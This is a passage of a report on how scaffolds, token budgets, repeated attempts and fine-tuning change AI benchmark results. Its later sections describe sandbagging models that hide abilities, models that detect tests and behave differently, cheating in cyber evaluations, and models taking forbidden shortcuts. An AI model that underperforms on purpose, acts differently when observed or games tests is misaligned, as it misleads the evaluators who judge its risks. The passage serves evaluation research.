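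An earlier analysis, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), collected other pairs of scores for the same model. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, while Epoch AI had measured 33% with its own tools. The last pair comes from two different testers, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. Brand and Denain attribute some of the low scores to the fact that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's set-up correctly. Developers train their models to work with some scaffolds more than others, so an evaluator who picks a scaffold unfamiliar to the model may be testing whether the model can use it.

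Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026, after which Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and their performance improved "significantly". The upgrade changed the scaffold, the testing environment and the token limits together, so the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

The connection to the model can matter as much as the prompt, tools or scaffold. Epoch AI ran the same openly available models through several hosting companies, using science questions with four possible answers. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests that came too quickly. Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally wouldn't do. An evaluator who didn't check for such errors could wrongly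 conclude that the model was weak.

### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

The most disputed scaffold this year is for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Early results looked like plain failures. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

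When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reviewed records of its play and found that the model spent a long time on every move but made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to interpret the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

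OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores come from a standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair. That is a good reason to keep a standard scaffold, although it can still suit one company's models better than another's.

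In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done with Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public ones:

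| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

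The best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, but they come from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use the same level, the difference is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Astra's score depends heavily on the effort setting in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where every run also cost less than the Standard run at the same setting.

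ARC Prize treats the two scores as answers to different questions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and makes it choose what to write down, so 62.7% is the score to use when comparing Astra with another company's model under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well Astra plays when it can use the memory features OpenAI built for it. Its 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do for somebody who uses it as OpenAI intends, and 62.7% would seriously underestimate that.

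Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Astra is evidently a much better player than Sol, but the popular comparison also credited the model with gains that came from its harness's better memory.

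The results also qualify METR's second conclusion about GPT-4. OpenAI had post-trained both Sol and Astra, yet two settings still made an enormous difference. OpenAI says this is because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the official scaffold removed that reasoning. Perhaps post-training leaves outsiders little to add only when the test resembles the conditions the developer trained the model for.

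### Re-tests that changed little

These cases are a poor guide to how often re-testing overturns a result, because people are more likely to write up a failure that was later overturned than one that stood. Suppose evaluators re-test 100 failures and 10 become successes. If they write up all 10 successes but only 10 of the other 90 re-tests, readers will conclude that half of all failures are mistaken, when the true figure is one in ten. The review by Davidson and colleagues has the same weakness, because it draws on papers written to introduce techniques that worked.

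Some re-tests find no clear change. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. An evaluator who tried several prompts and published the best score could have reported a 6-point gain from elicitation that was mostly due to chance.

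METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which re-estimated models' time horizons in January 2026, is a partial example of how test setup can change results. Some models' figures moved a lot, but the new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This is only modestly reassuring because those intervals were wide.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) tested more directly whether models work best in the scaffolds their developers build. It compared two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the general-purpose scaffolds METR had used to measure time horizons for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's scaffolds is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other adds a second copy of the model that suggests a strategy before each action. Neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to do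 any better, and METR's earlier, less thorough checks had given similar results. This suggests that METR's choice of scaffolds had not made its time horizons too low, and that a developer's own scaffold does not always get the best performance from its model.

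## How token budgets and repeated attempts change results

METR's general-purpose scaffolds performed well compared with the commercial ones. Besides choosing a scaffold, evaluators have to decide when to stop a run and how many times the model may try. A model that fails after a million tokens might have succeeded after two million, and one that fails on its only attempt might have succeeded on its fifth. These limits barely affect results on some benchmarks, but on others they cause evaluators to miss a good part of what a model can do.

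### Reading many budgets off one run

In a July post on measuring ability, METR (2026) writes an agent's score as a function of expenditure, s(x), where x can be money, tokens or time. A published score is usually the value of s at a single x. That value is enough for most purposes if the function levels off at a low x, but if the function keeps rising, the score depends on where the evaluator stopped. Yang and colleagues warn that their results don't make up a full curve of accuracy against budget, so Opus 5.5's 0.930 on the AtCoder problems is its accuracy at only one budget.

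Tracing the curve doesn't require a separate test for every budget. The evaluator can give the model one large budget, note when it first succeeded, and work out what a smaller budget would have shown. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, do this as follows. For run i, let sᵢ be the final score (1 if the model solved the task, 0 if it didn't), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

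Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the cumulative success curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, and succeeds three times, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens. The same five attempts give a score of 20% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

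This curve can never fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at every larger budget. Using it to estimate results under a smaller limit means assuming that the model would have worked the same way under that limit, which it may not have. Someone with a week for a job plans it differently from someone with a day, so METR would ideally tell both people and agents their budget in advance. METR says that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

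McFadyen and colleagues' token budgets also run out faster than their size suggests because they include everything the model reads as well as what it writes, while Yang and colleagues counted only the tokens it wrote. An agent may reread its history at every step. If it takes 100 steps and reads 100,000 tokens at each one, it uses 10 million tokens on reading alone.

Readers often can't tell which point on the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources describing tests on their benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token limit and 46% didn't specify how many answers the model could submit.

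### Cyber tasks with far larger budgets

Evaluators once had a decent reason to keep token budgets modest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that many earlier models plateaued quickly. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether this was still true. Each ran part of its private collection of hacking tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no attempt succeeded until AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

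AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its post's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

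At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hundred tasks with five runs each would then cost about $5,000 per model, which is affordable for an institute but adds up over many models and repeats. (Irregular suggests using the cost per success to choose a budget.)

AISI noted that the tasks were all cyber tasks and that there were too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffolds and how much from the models. Successes late in a run need the same checks as early ones. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer run gives a model more time to find a shortcut.

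### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then looked for the same effect outside hacking. They tested three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), running all six in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data from two cyber benchmarks, one that tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one that tested five models on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones.

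In the main experiment, a model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but software ended the run if another model judged three answers in a row to be the same.

Each model made ten runs at every task, five in each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold replied to each submission only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it told the model whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. (Whether such feedback gives part of the answer away is a separate dispute.)

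The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget was increased beyond the largest that published tests typically use. The figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
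|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
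| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spreads are nearly as large as the gains, so some models probably gained almost nothing while others gained 20 points or more. Adding 12 points to every model's score to correct for a small budget would therefore give badly wrong results for many of them. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training.

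TerminalBench gained 1.3 points from a budget increase of only 37%, which is a larger gain per tenfold increase than on Humanity's Last Exam. Its starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous. TerminalBench limits each task by time, and the team converted the longest limit, 3.3 hours, into tokens, although the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The small gains in the table therefore reflect how many tokens published tests already allow more than whether software tasks need large budgets.

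On HealthBench, however, which has the smallest usual budget of the five, a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. On HealthBench the models had no tools and could not tell from the conversation whether their advice was good. McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the grading or the scaffold hid an improvement.

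### Newer models gain more

On most of the benchmarks, newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues broke this improvement into three parts: whether a model could solve a task in at least two separate runs, how often it solved the tasks it could solve, and how many tokens a solution took. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones, and were more reliable on five. They used clearly fewer tokens per solution on only four. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving.

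A fixed token budget can understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. AISI estimated time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of every task tested. The pattern also has exceptions. Newer models did hardly any better on HealthBench, and AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

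AISI suggests that small budgets miss the hardest tasks in particular because the tasks that take people longest also need the most tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it compared the time a person would need to the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

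Even so, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the cap understates what models can do. But the cap keeps results comparable, and without it the best models would succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

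### More attempts

An evaluator can also spend extra tokens on new attempts instead of longer ones. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance of success on each independent attempt, p, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. METR cites AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million.

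These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is useful only to someone who can identify the successful attempt. METR cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. When no software could check the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

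McFadyen and colleagues measured repeated attempts in two ways. They compared a model's first submission in a run with its best later result in the same run. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

| Benchmark | Gain after the first submission | Solved by one long run | Solved by any of ten shorter runs |
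|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 14.2 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, letting a model use more than 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points, while letting it submit more than one answer added 14.4. Most published tests that state a submission limit allow only one. The token gains in the earlier table exclude most of the gain from extra submissions, because they are measured from a score that already counts every answer the model had submitted by the time it reached the usual budget.

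Some of the gain requires a judge who knows the right answer. In the condition without feedback, the team credited a run if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Part of HealthBench's jump from 50.1% to 78.4% may be noise from grading errors. The team compared the grader, GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models on answers where those two agreed. GPT-4o-mini scored 17% of the answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and 18% at least 0.2 too low. The team argues that such errors cancel out. They would in a plain average, but taking the best of ten runs favours answers that the grader overrated. This is much less of a problem for Humanity's Last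 Exam, where the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Whether to spend tokens on one run or several depends on how long the run has already lasted. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, where a solution can always improve. They compared the agents' progress with what fresh, independent attempts would achieve. Their yardstick has a neat derivation. If someone makes n + m equally good attempts, the best one falls among the n with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, those odds correspond to a difference of

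400 · log₁₀(n / m)

so ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 points.

The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At first, several gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a run was better than starting again. Later, every agent's overall gain fell below that rate. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. So when a long run stops making progress, the model may do better with a fresh start.

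### Deciding that a curve is flat

A plateau is the part of a curve where more budget adds almost nothing, but "almost nothing" needs a number. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling before the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percent and cap is the largest budget tested. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, dividing by it converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If g is below 1 point, the curve counts as having plateaued.

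Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at the 10-million-token cap. The last doubling added 3 points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 / 0.301), so the curve is still rising. It would count as flat if that doubling had added less than 0.3 points.

Few of these benchmarks have enough runs to measure a change of 0.3 points. Running 12 FrontierMath problems five times each gives 60 runs, so one extra success adds 1.7 points. If that success comes in the second half of the budget, g is 1.67 / 0.301, or about 5.5, and under the rule the curve counts as still rising. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs, two late successes are enough. Chance may therefore explain why the curve for Opus 4.5 was still rising there only without feedback, and the curve for Opus 4.6 only with it.

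The rule can also go wrong in the other direction. If none of 60 runs succeeds late, the curve is perfectly flat, but the true chance of a late success could still be nearly 5% per run, even if the runs were independent. That would make g about 16. Five runs at the same problem aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. McFadyen and colleagues present the cut-off only as a descriptive convention, and on FrontierMath it can't be used for much more than description.

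The rule is more informative when many models agree. On TerminalBench, the scores of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens, as were those of all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, the scores of all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

### Still rising at 100 million tokens

The Last Ones has the largest budgets of the seven. In this simulation, the model tries to take over a company's entire network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The score is the share of steps the model completes.

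AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs of the Anthropic model, each with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three runs, and it averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. AISI later reported that no model had finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

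McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau rule to five models on this task, with five runs each. Three models' scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview, in a newer checkpoint than the one AISI first tested, had levelled off at a high score, probably because some of its runs had already finished the attack.

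These curves come from only one network and a handful of runs. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in a single run adds 0.6 points and makes g about 2, so one lucky step late in a run is enough to turn a plateau into a rising curve. But the evidence that large budgets matter here doesn't depend on the rule, because several models made progress after 10 million tokens and the complete attacks all needed at least 30 million.

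### Where a result can stand

The case for treating a result as settled is strongest on HealthBench. On 100 tasks, the scores of six models from two companies levelled off early and barely changed with several hundred times the usual token budget. Someone who plans to use the same scaffold, without tools and with one run per conversation, has little reason to test again with a larger budget. These results don't cover a model with a medical search tool or a user who picks the best of ten separate runs.

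On SWE-Bench Pro, continuing the same run past 16 million tokens barely helped, but hardly any runs got near the 30-million-token cap. When models received feedback, 69% of runs ended with a correct answer, 31% ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 0.3% used up the budget. So while the result is good evidence about this way of continuing a run, it is weak evidence about what someone could do with 30 million tokens and a better plan.

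No token budget tried so far has settled how capable models are on the cyber tasks. A low score at 2.5 million tokens can't rule out an ability that appears at 50 million, and even 100 million was too little to find the limit of some models on The Last Ones. Models' limits are also unsettled on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and on FrontierMath for the newer models.

A result can still be final for someone whose token budget is fixed. If a firm will never use more than a million tokens on a task, it only needs the score at a million, even if scores rise steeply beyond that. For misuse, the relevant budget is however many tokens an attacker can afford, and AISI points out that this number grows as token prices fall.

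## What fine-tuning shows, and models that underperform on purpose

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike a larger token budget or a better prompt. The evaluator supplies examples of good answers, or a way to score the model's own answers, and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. This can reveal an ability that the prompts tried so far have not, though people dispute whether the training sometimes creates the ability instead.

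Fine-tuning also needs more access than prompting. An outside evaluator needs the model's weights or a fine-tuning service run by the developer, which may restrict what they can train.

### Hiding an ability and trying to get it back

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know, and few natural examples exist. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much ability there was to recover because they could also test the models with the password.

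They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the capability, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a test of translating French words. A password-locked model possesses a capability that it exhibits only when given the password.

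The team used programming problems, mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, explanations of faults in code, and an artificial task in which the model applies simple functions one after another. On tasks that required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a worked solution. Demonstrations from one area often recovered hidden performance in others too, but fine-tuning was not very effective when the examples came only from an area where the team had not hidden any performance.

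Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem than scarce ones. When the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well below its own performance with the password, however many examples it got. An evaluator could face this problem with a model that is better than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this problem weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

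An evaluator without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer, which is enough to use reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the team trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults, but it did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model started out imitating a very weak model.

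Reinforcement learning relies on correct answers to learn from, so it can fail on a model that has the ability but almost never shows it. If one answer in 20 is correct at the start, a round of 640 answers contains about 32 correct ones. If only one in 10,000 is correct, the chance of seeing even one in a round is about 6%.

These locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock. The team added the lock to most of them at the end of training, and small models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also studied how well evaluators can recover password-locked abilities. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), both prompting and further training easily unlock the earlier models, so a method may work on them because the lock is weak.

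### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, an evaluator usually doesn't know which models are hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a contest to measure how much harder this makes the evaluator's job. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, by the model or by its developer's design. In this study by researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

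Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third was an exact copy of the weak model the blue team used for comparison, padded to look larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. In the second, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune them. The table shows the probability of sandbagging the team assigned to each model.

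| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages at times | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its probability estimates probably exaggerate its confidence, because it could win only by giving sandbaggers at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and honest models at most 50%.

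Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked like honest ones. One question listed some furniture and 11 musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. Cedar answered 11 with the password, but without it Cedar listed the trombones as a single item and answered 8, much as the weaker model did. Prompting didn't expose Cedar either. The blue team tried 16 system prompts as well as worked examples, and many of them, including some with no apparent connection to the task, raised the honest models' scores as much as Cedar's, or more.

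Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a correct solution. On every task where the team tried this with Cedar, it scored higher than it had with the password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak improved by about 35 percentage points. As in the earlier study, the choice of examples mattered. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the hidden performance in either.

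This is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove this kind of sandbagging, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning can identify sandbagging. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on science questions, so a rise after training does not prove that a model had been holding back. The size of the rise also does not show how much a model had held back, since Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from the password. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

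The final game also included only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that if a model sandbags because of goals it acquired in training, it might be harder to get it to perform at its full ability, and it might resist the attempt. It might also be easier to catch, if its written reasoning revealed the sandbagging.

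Researchers are looking for methods that need less training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it sandbags and when it answers honestly, then alters selected components. An evaluator doesn't have the password, so the method replaces the honest condition with a technique that requires no demonstrations or training but recovers only part of the hidden ability.

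### What a low score takes for granted

The usual reading of a low score assumes that the model tried. If it did, better elicitation lowers m, the chance that a test misses an ability. Sandbagging puts a floor under m. Let s be the chance that a capable model would deliberately fail, in a way that the evaluator's methods can't undo. Then the chance of missing the ability is

s + (1 − s) · m

In the earlier example, a model has a 30% chance of having an ability before the test, and a strong effort has m = 0.1. If s is zero, the chance that the model has the ability after a failure is about 4%. It rises to 6% if s is 5%, and to 19% if s is 50%. In that last case, even a perfect search for prompts, with m at zero, would only lower it to 18%. Fine-tuning that works on sandbagging models lowers s.

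So a low score is much less informative if deliberate failure is a realistic possibility, but only slightly less informative if it is unlikely. Before considering deliberate failure, an evaluator should check for more ordinary reasons for the score. A refusal is usually visible in the transcript because the model openly declines. A formatting failure is also visible, as when the model calls a tool incorrectly or puts a correct answer where the grader can't find it. The remaining ordinary reason is inability, where the model tries in earnest and still can't do the task.

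These can be hard to separate. Oak often underperformed by failing tool calls, which honest models also do. A model may also answer a dangerous question vaguely because its safety training taught it to, without saying that it refuses. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, relays a warning from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that a model could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instruct it to or on its own.

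One test for deliberate failure is whether someone scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test. It comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it on patients who may be faking a memory problem. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, while scoring well below chance requires recognising the right answers and avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

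*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across four positions, which looks like guessing. The test would also miss Cedar, because a model that imitates a weaker one can stay well above chance. So although a score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, a score at or above chance doesn't rule it out.

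### Do models know when they are being tested?

To sandbag only during tests, a model has to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Models have been able to do this fairly well for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from evaluations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All nine models classified too many transcripts as tests.

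A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it has no plan to deceive. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model recognised many alignment tests and then generally behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone.

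OpenAI's more recent results are in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and the gaps ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use cases.

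The models' success depended on what they took the test to be about. When a model's reasoning correctly identified respect for warnings as the aim, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had reason to distrust the warning, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. These are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right aim substantially raised success and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. The test cases and real cases matched only approximately.

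In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concluded that when a model recognises a test, misbehaviour can look rarer or more common than it is. It added that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. It also said that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

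In one small experiment, mentioning testing was enough to change a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task.

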